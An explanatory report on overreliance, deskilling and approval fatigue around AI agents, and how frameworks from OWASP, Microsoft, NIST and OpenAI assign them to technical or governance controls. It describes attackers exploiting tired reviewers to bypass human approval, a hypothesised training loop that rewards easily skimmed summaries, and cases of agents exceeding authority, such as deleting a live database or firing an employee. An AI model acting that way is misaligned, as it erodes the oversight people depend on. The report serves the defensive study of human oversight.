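# Why some AI risks resist technical controls and are assigned to governance

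## What are technical and governance controls, and what are the three cases?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) guard against its failures in two ways. They can change the system, for instance by adding a filter that blocks certain outputs, or they can change how people work with it, by writing a policy, running a training course or appointing a reviewer. Published lists of AI risks often separate the two approaches, and some failures tend to be listed under policy and training. Three of these failures concern the people around the system: staff accept wrong output, they lose the ability to do the work themselves, and reviewers stop paying attention. Engineers may be able to do little about such failures. The people who compile the lists may also file them under management out of habit.

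A list of this kind, together with the controls it recommends, is called a framework. Organisations use frameworks to decide what to guard against and who is responsible for it. The developer is the organisation that builds the AI model or product (the "provider" in EU law). The deployer is the organisation that uses the product in its own work.

### Two kinds of control

A technical control is a safeguard built into the AI system or its interface, which works without anyone having to remember a rule. A governance control works through people and organisations, such as a policy, a training course, a staffing rule, an audit or a legal duty. The distinction comes from older fields. In computer security, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *technical controls* as safeguards that an information system carries out through its hardware, software or firmware, and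 *operational controls* as safeguards that people carry out. In workplace safety, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) recommends a *Hierarchy of Controls* to employers. It ranks engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, above training, job rotation and rest breaks, because engineering controls work without significant human interaction, while training and rotation need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. A risk assigned to governance therefore gets a kind of control that safety specialists rank lower.

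A coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer, may issue a command that deletes a company's live database. One technical control to prevent this is an automated check that scans every command and blocks destructive ones. A governance control for the same danger is a company rule that an engineer must review any command that touches the live database.

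An approval prompt, in which an AI agent asks a person's permission before taking an action, falls between technical and governance controls. The software shows the prompt automatically, but the protection depends on the person who reads it. In the study behind Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which the experimenters swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so the gap may be smaller in real work.

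The old classes have lost favour in computer security because of mixed cases like this one. NIST no longer sorts the controls in its main security catalogue into technical, operational and management classes, because it could not always tell which class a control belonged to.

This report treats interface design as technical because developers set in software what a prompt shows, how often it appears and whether one click is enough. Frameworks disagree on this. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act makes "appropriate human-machine interface tools" part of how developers must design high-risk systems. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), which sorts 831 recommended measures, includes human oversight in its definition of the governance category, and none of its four technical subcategories covers the interface. The *Model AI Governance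 Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, lists human approvals among an agent's built-in controls, alongside access limits and guardrails, but covers the design of human oversight under accountability, separately from technical controls.

### One firm, three failures

A firm might use an AI agent to match suppliers' invoices to purchase orders and prepare the payments. The clerks who used to do the matching would now review the agent's work, and someone would have to respond to an approval prompt before each payment is sent.

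In the third week, the agent matches an invoice to an order the firm has already paid for. The clerk reads the agent's tidy summary and approves the payment without checking the order history, which is one click away and would show the earlier payment within a minute.

This is overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI output when checking it would have been worth the effort. The definition takes effort into account because no clerk can check everything, and a discrepancy of a few pence may not deserve ten minutes. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses the word somewhat more broadly, to include handing a task to the system when one should not have, and stresses that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. For example, the clerk may distrust the agent but approve anyway because the payment run closes at five.

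Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against other available evidence, is one of several causes of overreliance. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes it as over-trusting an automated system that has performed reliably in the past. The wording of Article 14 conflates this tendency with overreliance itself. The distinction matters because a warning about bias will not help a clerk who over-relies on a system for lack of time to check its output.

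The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A clerk who rejected every match would never overrely, but the firm would get nothing from the agent. Any test of a remedy therefore has to count both the correct and the wrong outputs that people reject.

By the third month, each clerk answers a couple of hundred prompts a day and only glances at each one. Oversight fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as the number of things to review grows. For permission prompts, it is usually called approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". In Anthropic's tester study, people refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

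A high approval rate is weaker evidence than that decline. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are probably safe, so an alert reviewer would approve most of them too. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. This suggests that repeated approval can come from habit or haste as well as from earned trust.

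Some failures that look like fatigue happen because the prompt gives the reviewer too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of coding agents and the files they handle, points out that prompts show a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, if the firm's prompt reads only "release batch 4471", even a fully rested clerk can't tell whether to approve it.

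A year later, the agent is out of service for a week and the clerks must match invoices by hand. Those with ten years' experience are slow and miss things. The clerk who joined after the agent arrived has never matched invoices by hand. Both are examples of deskilling, which is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because an AI system does the work that would have built or maintained it. The way to detect deskilling is to measure unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task without the AI system.

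Overreliance happens in a single decision, whereas deskilling develops over months of use, and Ibrahim and colleagues note that dependence and overreliance can each occur without the other. A clerk who approved only correct matches would still be out of practice by the end of the year. They concede that losing a narrow skill to a very reliable tool may not matter much, as when calculators made people slower at mental arithmetic. But they worry that language models, the text-generating systems behind today's agents, are less reliable than calculators and take over broader abilities such as writing and critical reasoning.

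In the firm, each failure makes the others more likely. Tired clerks approve wrong matches. Each match they approve without reading is a missed chance to practise, and clerks who are out of practice take longer over every check, so the same queue tires them sooner. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Australian government, describe a similar process, which they call "oversight saturation". In their account, reviewers over-trust the output, repeated requests make approval reflexive, disengagement may follow, and over time the reviewers may lose the knowledge they need to review. They warn that all this can be well advanced before any particular failure gets through. The firm therefore can't infer much about the state of its reviewers from a clean record.

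Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarise the argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not report having observed it. If a developer trains the next version of the agent on users' approvals, an approval from a tired user counts as evidence of good work, and training may come to favour confident summaries that are easy to skim.

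### Fewer errors, or more errors caught

The firm can reduce its wrong payments through error reduction, which makes the AI system wrong less often, and through reliance reduction, which makes people more likely to catch the errors that remain.

Suppose the agent prepares 1,000 payments a month and gets 50 wrong, and the clerks catch 30 of those. Twenty wrong payments go out. With N outputs, an error rate e and a catch rate c, the number that slips through is

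N × e × (1 − c).

Error reduction lowers e and reliance reduction raises c. If the developer cuts the errors to 10 a month and the clerks still catch three in five, four slip through. If the clerks stop looking because they see so few errors, and catch only one in ten, nine slip through, which is still better than twenty. In general, if the proportional cut in errors is larger than the share that people used to catch, fewer errors slip through even if people then catch none. Here the cut is 80% and the old catch rate was 60%.

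That calculation favours reducing errors, but it holds only while the volume of work and the cost of each error stay the same. A firm may respond to the agent's improvement by giving it 10,000 payments a month. At the new error rate, 100 are wrong, and if the clerks catch one in ten, 90 go out. The remaining errors may also be the hardest to detect. Ibrahim and colleagues argue, but have not measured, that mistakes become harder to detect as systems become more capable, because the output around them is so convincing.

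Error reduction and reliance reduction can each be done through technical or governance controls. Anthropic's automated check reduces errors by technical means, because fewer dangerous commands run even though nobody has become more attentive. A technical way to reduce reliance would be for the interface to make the clerk record her own match before it displays the agent's, which Mitchell and colleagues list as "pre-commitment". A course on the agent's typical mistakes would be a governance control with the same aim. More accurate models therefore do not prove that people have become better at catching errors, and engineers may still be able to reduce the harm when a warning label changes nobody's behaviour.

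Deskilling fits this scheme badly, because the clerks would fall out of practice even if the agent made every payment correctly.

### What remains, and what "resists" can mean

Residual risk is the risk left after the chosen controls are in place. According to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), it falls directly on end users and on affected people and communities. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9* of the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must ensure that residual risk is acceptable. They must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then apply mitigation and control measures to the risks they cannot eliminate, and provide deployers with information and, where appropriate, training.

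In Anthropic's study, such a remainder consisted of the 116 dangerous commands, out of 1,053, that the automated check let through. Anthropic acknowledges that the check does not eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which assigns part of the remainder to a governance control. The testers had refused six of those 116 commands. An engineer who reviews a few important changes a week may do far better than a tester late in a long session, but the result is a reason not to assume that human review will catch what the software missed.

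A claim that a risk "resists technical controls" can therefore mean different things. It can mean that engineering cannot reduce the risk. In that case, the clerks go on accepting wrong matches at the same rate whatever the developer does to the model or the screen. A developer cannot change some causes from inside the product, such as the clerks' workload or a bonus for speed, and NIST notes that developers often do not know how a system will be used.

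A more modest claim is that engineering reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, as with the automated check. Mitchell and colleagues are making this claim when they write that no interface improvement alone fully addresses the fatigue of sustained sessions, since they also recommend many interface improvements.

In another case, engineering could reduce the risk, but nobody has a reason to do it. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers of AI agents largely measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and they cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to curb overreliance. The automated check did not face this obstacle. Anthropic reports that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. By contrast, a screen that makes the clerk work out her own answer first adds time to every invoice, so a vendor may find it hard to sell.

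The three cases look much alike from outside, because in each the products on sale lack an adequate safeguard and the firm relies on training its clerks instead, but different evidence distinguishes them. If a redesigned screen halved wrong approvals in an experiment, that would refute the claim that engineering cannot help, and it would also show how many wrong approvals remain. If vendors then didn't use the design, incentives would be the more likely explanation for the missing safeguard. The evidence on overreliance, deskilling and oversight fatigue has to be sorted by case, since a finding that supports one may be irrelevant to the other two.

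## Which AI risks do frameworks treat as governance problems?

Frameworks rarely label a risk "technical" or "governance". Readers have to infer the assignment from the heading and the recommended controls, which can conflict. For example, a heading may name a human failing while most of the controls fix the model. Of the three cases, overreliance appears in most of the well-known general frameworks, with a mixture of controls. Deskilling appears in few. Microsoft gives a form of it its own entry but recommends nothing aimed at preventing it. Oversight fatigue appears mainly as a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

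### Overreliance becomes misinformation

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the ten most serious security risks in applications built on large language models (LLMs). Its 2023 list put overreliance ninth. The entry, *LLM09*, describes a model that gives wrong information "in an authoritative manner" to people or systems that trust it without checking. In one example, a software team accepts the model's code along with its insecure default settings.

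The entry recommends eight preventive measures, five of which aim to make the output correct more often. Developers should compare several answers to the same question and filter out inconsistent ones, cross-check output against trusted sources, fine-tune the model (train it further, for instance on material from the relevant field), automatically validate output against known facts, and split complex tasks into smaller ones. Two other measures help users judge the output, by informing them of the model's limits and by adding warnings and labels to the interface. The last is a governance control, a set of secure coding rules for programmers who use the model.

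This count is open to some dispute because OWASP does not specify whether software or a person should do the cross-checking. If a person does it, the measure belongs with reliance reduction, but error reduction would still be the largest group, with four of the eight measures. Although the heading named a human failing, a developer who followed the advice would have spent most of the effort on the model.

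In the 2025 edition, which Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates to November 2024, OWASP replaced the heading "Overreliance" with "Misinformation". OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* calls overreliance "a related issue" that worsens the impact of false output. Although the new heading names a failing of the model, a smaller share of the advice concerns the model than in the earlier edition.

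| Purpose of the measure | "Overreliance" (2023) | "Misinformation" (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Error reduction | Comparing and filtering answers; cross-checking against trusted sources; fine-tuning; automatic validation; splitting up tasks | Retrieving verified information from trusted databases; fine-tuning; automatic validation |
| Reliance reduction | Telling users about risks and limits; warnings and labels in the interface | Cross-checking by users and human oversight; telling users about risks and limits; labels in the interface; user training |
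| Rules for programmers | Secure coding practices | Secure coding practices |

None of the eight measures OWASP listed for overreliance in 2023 was staff training. The 2025 revision dropped overreliance as a heading but added training, a typical governance control. The 2025 entry recommends "comprehensive training" for users and training for human reviewers so that they avoid overreliance. OWASP does not explain the addition in the entry, so the addition is not evidence that anyone had tried the technical measures and found them inadequate.

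### What the incident data changed

In August 2026, misinformation rose from ninth to seventh place on OWASP's list after OWASP changed how it ranks risks. In earlier editions, practitioners ranked the risks using their own judgement. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, describes the change as testing that expertise "against thousands of real-world incidents" (OWASP, 2026).

According to the security firm ReversingLabs, OWASP gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Using classifiers, it found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. The project leaders kept more weight on the vote because they feared that one noisy year of data could override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

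Misinformation showed the widest gap between the two sources. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the document, misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record. A weighted average of ranks shows how much the weights matter, although OWASP may have combined its scores differently. A risk that ranked ninth in the vote and second in the incident record would score 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25, close to misinformation's final place. With equal weights, it would score 5.5.

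Commentators offer two explanations for the low vote. Invicti argues that many teams still judge the risk by older uses of language models, when a wrong answer only appeared in a chat window. Today an agent may act on the answer, so an error can cause a wrong payment or a needless emergency repair. Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, thinks practitioners vote for what worries them, while the incident record shows what has caused harm. Neither explanation is based on a survey of the voters' reasons. Security specialists may also rank misinformation low because they are trained to look for attackers, and it often involves none.

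By contrast, voters ranked prompt injection first, although incident counts alone would have left it out of the top ten. In this kind of attack, someone gives a model input that makes it depart from its developer's intentions. OWASP attributes the low count to strong defences, which leave few successful attacks to appear in public databases. That is plausible, but incident counts alone cannot confirm it, because a minor risk would also produce few incidents.

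The choice of databases may also have affected the result. A vulnerability database mostly records flaws that someone could exploit, whereas a database of AI harms can include cases where a chatbot simply gave bad advice. If misinformation ranked high largely because of the harm database, the old vote and the new data would differ partly because they cover different kinds of events.

The higher rank is therefore weak evidence that people overrely more than practitioners had thought. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the 2026 definition covers false or unsupported output that is credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. In the last two cases, nobody may have read the output. The magazine says the recommended measures include basing answers on authoritative sources and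 verifying claims before the model acts on them, both of which reduce errors.

The 2026 edition also puts more weight on technical controls that limit the harm from errors, rather than preventing errors or helping people notice them. It advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to limit what a fooled model can damage. In the invoice firm, the developer could prevent the agent from paying any supplier whose bank details had changed that week. Some mistakes would then cost the firm less, although the agent would make just as many and the clerks would be no more alert.

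The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre likewise treats overreliance as partly an engineering problem. Its guidance recommends human review for high-impact output, but under a technology heading it also advises organisations to link answers to their sources and to avoid systems in which a model's response triggers payments or other changes without checks.

### Microsoft's two treatments of the human reviewer

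Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. Its April 2025 paper, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues), sorts 27 failures of AI agents into security failures and safety failures. A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, for instance when an attacker changes the agent's goal. A safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and typically harms users or society.

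"Organizational knowledge loss" is one of the safety failures. In the example, a company hands its financial record-keeping to an agent, and the agent's supplier goes out of business. Nobody at the company knows how to produce the accounts or how the agent produced them, so the staff cannot do the work by hand or set up a replacement. Bryan and colleagues warn that such losses could make organisations less able to cope with outages, and that worry about these losses could tie them to one vendor.

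This is close to deskilling but somewhat broader, because an organisation can also lose contacts and shared knowledge when agents attend meetings in place of staff. Bryan and colleagues classify it as "a subset of overreliance" and cite OWASP's 2023 entry on the related effect, although OWASP had dropped that heading five months earlier. The classification is questionable because the agent's accounts may have been correct every year. It may also lead a developer to assume that a more accurate agent would prevent the loss.

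The paper names seven areas of mitigation:

- separate identities for agents
- protection of the agent's memory
- control over the order of its steps
- isolation from other systems
- design of the user experience
- logging and monitoring
- defences against malicious instructions in outside material

None of the mitigations recommended in Microsoft's taxonomy aims to preserve what people know. The advice to developers about protecting memory concerns the agent's memory. Logs of the agent's actions might help a company reconstruct a lost process, but Bryan and colleagues recommend them for consent, auditing and detecting failures. Microsoft promises in the introduction to suggest mitigations for each category of harm, yet the entry on knowledge loss contains only a description, its likely effects and the example.

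Microsoft's taxonomy lists knowledge loss as a risk but does not make anyone responsible for reducing it. The entry recommends no staffing rule, practice schedule or training course, so it would be misleading to say that Microsoft assigns the risk to governance.

Bryan and colleagues instead classify reviewer fatigue as a security failure, under "human-in-the-loop bypass", because an attacker can exploit a tired reviewer to get a harmful action approved. They classify it as a safety failure when an approval prompt gives too little information for meaningful consent, as with the invoice firm's "release batch 4471". They add that knowledge loss makes this worse, since users may be unable to judge a request even when they have the information.

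Microsoft's taxonomy has no entry for fatigue without an attacker. Its definitions count a clerk's inattention as a security failure only when an attacker has worn the clerk down, although a clerk who stops reading after two hundred legitimate prompts is just as inattentive. Anthropic's testers showed this kind of fatigue when they became less careful over an ordinary working session.

Version 2.0, from June 2026, widened this difference. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reports that human-in-the-loop bypass was the failure its testers exploited most consistently during a year of exercises. Microsoft now advises companies to audit the design of approvals "as a security control". It recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or could do wide damage, approval prompts that describe the agent's actual commands rather than repeat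 the agent's account of them, and monitoring for unusual patterns of requests.

Most of these measures would also help a clerk who is not under attack. The exercises cannot show how much they would help, because the testers were looking for ways to get past the reviewer and did not measure how attention declines in normal work. Microsoft also gives no figures for its successes, so its ranking of the failures is hard to compare with other evidence.

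Microsoft does not mention organisational knowledge loss in its announcement. All seven new categories describe attacks or disclosures that help an attacker, and the four new groups of mitigations concern suppliers' components, trust between agents, approvals and the material an agent accumulates during a session. Knowledge loss probably remains where it was, since Microsoft describes the revision as an addition and announces no removals. A year of testing with simulated attacks was unlikely to produce evidence about it anyway, because people lose skills over months of successful use.

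### Other frameworks

OWASP made a similar change of emphasis in a separate list for AI agents, published in December 2025. Its ninth entry, ASI09, is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) summarises it as someone exploiting over-trust in agents to manipulate people or extract sensitive data. This summary treats over-trust as the condition that makes an attack possible, so it poorly fits a clerk who approves an agent's accidental error, even though the clerk over-trusts the agent in the same way.

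Another OWASP project, the AI Exchange, does use "governance" as a label. OWASP's *General controls* labels each organisational control a "governance control". The "AI program" control includes an inventory of AI projects, assigned responsibilities and AI literacy training. Its notes list overreliance and underreliance among the risks of an unfamiliar technology. OWASP concedes that one could call this control "out of scope for cybersecurity". OWASP has therefore presented overreliance to application developers as a weakness with mostly technical remedies, and to managers as one reason for a governance programme.

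NIST separates the model's error from the person's response. Its *Generative AI Profile* (2024) describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. "Confabulation" covers false content that the model presents with confidence. "Human-AI Configuration" covers arrangements between people and systems that can lead to automation bias, overreliance, emotional entanglement or an unjustified aversion to using the system. This division avoids a difficulty in OWASP's list, where one heading covers both a faulty answer and a careless reader. Loss of skill is not one of NIST's twelve risks.

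The *MIT AI Risk Repository* (Slattery and colleagues, 2024) catalogues risks collected from other frameworks but does not recommend controls. It lists "overreliance and unsafe use" and "loss of human agency and autonomy" under human-computer interaction. The second is the closest category to deskilling and includes the possibility that people who delegate decisions become mentally weaker. The heading does not specify who should act, since designers, employers and users all shape that interaction. The companion catalogue of mitigations by Saeri and colleagues assigns human oversight to governance.

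Two frameworks leave out most of these risks by design because they focus on security. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems. ATLAS grew out of a matrix of security failures that Microsoft says it compiled with MITRE and 11 other organisations in 2020. Google presents its Secure AI Framework (SAIF, 2023) as a way to build and deploy AI systems securely, and the accompanying risk map includes data poisoning, prompt injection and model theft. Deskilling is outside the scope of a security framework, so its absence is not evidence that engineers cannot prevent it.

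| Framework | Overreliance | Deskilling | Oversight fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP list for LLM applications, 2023 | Own entry, ninth; mostly error reduction | No entry | No entry |
| OWASP list for LLM applications, 2025 | "A related issue" under Misinformation, ninth; adds user training | No entry | No entry; recommends trained reviewers |
| OWASP list for LLM applications, 2026 | Part of Misinformation, seventh | No entry | No entry |
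| OWASP list for agents, 2025 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, when someone exploits it | No entry | No entry of its own |
| Microsoft taxonomy, 2025 | Named as the parent of knowledge loss; no entry of its own | Organizational knowledge loss, a safety failure; no matching mitigation | Security failure when an attacker exploits it |
| Microsoft taxonomy, 2026 | No new category | No new category | Security failure; redesigned approvals |
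| NIST *Generative AI Profile* | Human-AI Configuration | No category of its own | No category of its own |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Overreliance and unsafe use | Closest category: loss of human agency and autonomy | No category of its own |
| MITRE ATLAS and Google SAIF | Outside the main scope | Outside the main scope | Relevant only if an attacker exploits it |

### OpenAI moves two risks in 2025

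OpenAI reclassified two risks that involve a model's influence on people. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company measures before releasing a model, and which safeguards a high result requires. The first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Version 2, from April 2025, no longer tracked persuasion.

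The new version gave five criteria for tracking a capability. The capability must have a plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defined as on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be "net new", meaning people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

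OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The restrictions and investigations are governance controls, but the rules for model behaviour are partly technical because OpenAI trains its models to follow them.

Persuasion no longer fitted the criteria, probably because propaganda existed before 2021 and its effects usually build up gradually. Neither reason depends on whether engineers can make a model less manipulative. Deskilling would probably fail the same test, because it is slow and some of the lost skill may return with practice. A framework for catastrophic harm would exclude deskilling even if a simple change to the product could prevent it.

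The other risk, emotional reliance, came to be treated more as an engineering problem. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. The term means an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot at the expense of other relationships, well-being or obligations. It differs from overreliance because a user can be attached to a chatbot whose answers are all correct. Like overreliance, though, it is a failure in the user's life that a company could have addressed with only advice and warnings.

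OpenAI made the risk of user dependence testable by measuring the model's replies rather than the user's behaviour. A developer cannot easily observe whether a user is neglecting friends, but it can score whether replies encourage exclusive attachment or point the user towards other people. The test makes the developer responsible for something it can change. Good scores do not establish that users become less dependent, which would require a study of the users.

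### Attackers, readers and available tests

These cases let us test the common-sense explanation that frameworks assign a human failing to technical controls when an attacker can exploit it and the framework's readers are security engineers, and otherwise assign it to policy and training. In most frameworks the two conditions occur together, because people who write for security engineers usually write about attackers. Microsoft and OWASP come closest to separating them.

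Microsoft's taxonomy supports the part about attackers. It classes a reviewer's lapse as a security problem when someone induces it but has no entry for a lapse that comes from routine work, although the reviewers and the approval prompt are the same in both cases. The later version gives detailed design measures for the security problem. This attention may have come from the security label, or from the testers' repeated success regardless of the label. Probably both contributed, since Microsoft would not have tested approvals so thoroughly if it had regarded them as a training matter.

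OWASP's publications give some support to the point about readers. OWASP (2026) describes its list for LLM applications as a guide for developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers, who can change or buy a product. The first version of the list's overreliance entry dealt mainly with the model. The AI Exchange page is written for whoever runs an organisation's AI programme, and its response to overreliance is literacy training. But the intended audience does not fully explain the choice of controls. The 2025 entry added user training without any obvious change of audience, and Microsoft names governance and risk professionals among its intended readers but offers them no control for knowledge loss.

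Several cases contradict the claim about attackers. OWASP's 2025 entry includes a medical chatbot whose poor information harms patients, and says the company is at risk with "no need for an active attacker". Excessive agency, giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, can also cause damage without an attacker. In Microsoft's example, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent fires them. Yet excessive agency rose to third place in OWASP's 2026 list, and Invicti reports that the vote and the incident data agreed on it more clearly than on almost any other entry. Security practitioners are evidently willing to rank a risk highly even if it doesn't require an attacker.

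OpenAI's decisions fit the explanation even less. The company removed persuasion from its main framework for dangerous capabilities, even though persuasion has obvious attackers, such as the organisers of influence operations. It also added emotional reliance, which needs no attacker, to its standard tests.

A better explanation of these exceptions is that developers take on a risk when they already have a control or a test for it. Security engineers have restricted permissions for decades, so they know how to handle an agent with too many. OpenAI had a way to score replies for emotional reliance. None of these frameworks has a control or a test for deskilling, which shows up in how people perform unaided, and a developer cannot see that in the model's output. This explanation was formed after the fact and rests on a handful of cases, but it can be tested. If a vendor developed an easy way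 to measure users' unaided performance, deskilling should begin to appear in technical frameworks, even with no attacker involved.

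## Have problems blamed on users been solved by engineering before?

Before today's AI, organisations blamed users for failures that engineers later reduced by changing the equipment. Four documented cases involve wartime pilots who pulled the wrong lever, employees who typed their passwords into fake websites, web users who clicked through warnings, and drivers who stopped watching the road while the car steered. Engineering worked best where designers could specify the mistake in advance. It has worked least well for drivers, whose task most resembles reviewing an AI agent.

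### Pilots who pulled the wrong lever

During the Second World War, crews of certain American aircraft often landed safely and then raised the wheels when they meant to raise the wing flaps. Accident reports called this "pilot error". *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) recounts how the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated the problem in 1943. He noticed that the wheel and flap controls sat side by side and were usually identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47, the two controls were apart and worked differently, and crews never made the mistake. This suggests that the cockpit design was the cause, since poor training or carelessness should have affected C-47 crews too.

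To fix this, Chapanis put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the flap control. Roscoe says that crews of the modified aircraft stopped making the mistake. Walsh says the change "virtually eliminated" it (*How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, 2022). Neither gives accident counts, and Roscoe relied largely on his own recollections and correspondence, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

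In 1947 the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones analysed pilots' accounts of 460 errors in operating aircraft controls. In a passage Walsh quotes, they wrote that engineers were usually held responsible for accidents caused by faulty equipment, and the people in charge of selection, training and operations for those caused by pilots' errors. This is close to the modern division between technical and governance controls. Fitts and Jones thought the division in their day was misleading, because practically all pilots reported such errors, whatever their experience or skill. Experience did not eliminate the errors, though the accounts could not show whether experienced pilots made them as often as beginners.

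A companion study, the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), covers 270 errors in reading instruments. The most common, at 13% of the total, was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet. Fitts and Jones predicted that better instruments could eliminate most of the errors, though only after much more research.

*Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, a newspaper report on what was probably the 460-error study, attributes only one error in eight to confusion between wheels and flaps. Nearly a fifth of the errors were things pilots forgot to do, which a differently shaped knob would not prevent. An accident investigator quoted in the article wanted both standard cockpits and more training.

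Pilots have still made the slip since the redesign, but in reverse. Roscoe says the shaped controls became standard worldwide after the war, but AAIB (2006), a bulletin from Britain's air accident investigators, describes a crew who raised the flaps instead of the wheels after take-off. The stall warning went off at about 750 feet. AIN (2026), an aviation news service, reports the same mistake on a Dash 8 in 2018, which investigators classified as human error. Two incidents are not enough to estimate the rate, which may be very low, but they show that the mistake is still possible.

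One possible reason nobody had changed the levers sooner is that psychologists had usually accepted whatever the engineers built and studied how to help people adapt to it (Fitts, 1949, *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*). Roscoe suggests a practical reason, which is that the managers of an operation can improve selection and training more readily than they can redesign equipment, even though redesign can make the greatest difference. A squadron commander could order extra lessons but could not redesign a bomber. Similarly, the invoice firm can train its clerks next week, but only the vendor can change the agent's approval screen. A problem can therefore be assigned to training because the people who first have to deal with it can't change the design.

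### Employees who fall for phishing

In a phishing attack, someone sends a deceptive message to make the recipient reveal a password or open a harmful file. Employers commonly respond with awareness training. To measure its effect, they send fake phishing emails and count how many people fall for them. Many also use "embedded" training, which shows employees a short lesson as soon as they fall for a fake email.

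The largest trial of such training was a randomised experiment at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), their paper on the experiment, concludes that the training offered limited value. Mirian told KPBS that employees who had just taken the annual course were as likely to click as those who had taken it up to a year earlier (*Study concludes cybersecurity training doesn't work*, 2025). Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*, reports from the researchers' conference talk that training reduced phishing failures by just 1.7%.

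One likely reason is that few people read the lessons. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, 75% of users spent a minute or less on the embedded material, and a third closed the page immediately. HR Reporter's *Cybersecurity training fails to stop phishing* reports that employees who completed an interactive lesson had a 19% lower failure rate afterwards. But few completed one, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

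Training may even backfire. In an earlier company study, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), 801 employees in the group offered voluntary training clicked on two or more fake emails, compared with 647 in the group without it. Some may have felt protected by their employer's security systems, but the researchers did not establish the cause. They did not test mandatory training.

Some evidence favors training. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees through a year of simulated attacks with immediate feedback. The share who fell for them dropped from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. Because this compares later months with January, changes in staff or in the emails could explain part of the drop. Ho and colleagues' comparison of trained and untrained employees is a better test of training's effect. *Content, Nudges and Incentives*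 (2024) describes the wider research as contradictory. It also notes that some recent studies found improvements even though most participants had not read the material, which suggests that the reminder may sometimes matter more than the content.

Even the favourable result leaves a large organisation exposed, because an attacker might need to fool only one employee. At a failure rate of 4.2%, an attacker who emailed 20,000 employees would fool 840 of them.

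With a hardware security key, an employee does not need to spot a fake website. The key is a small device that the employee plugs in or taps when signing in. The browser sends the key the site's web address, and the key produces a valid response only for the address where the employee registered it. A copy of the company's sign-in page has a different address, so an attacker cannot use the employee's key to enter the real site.

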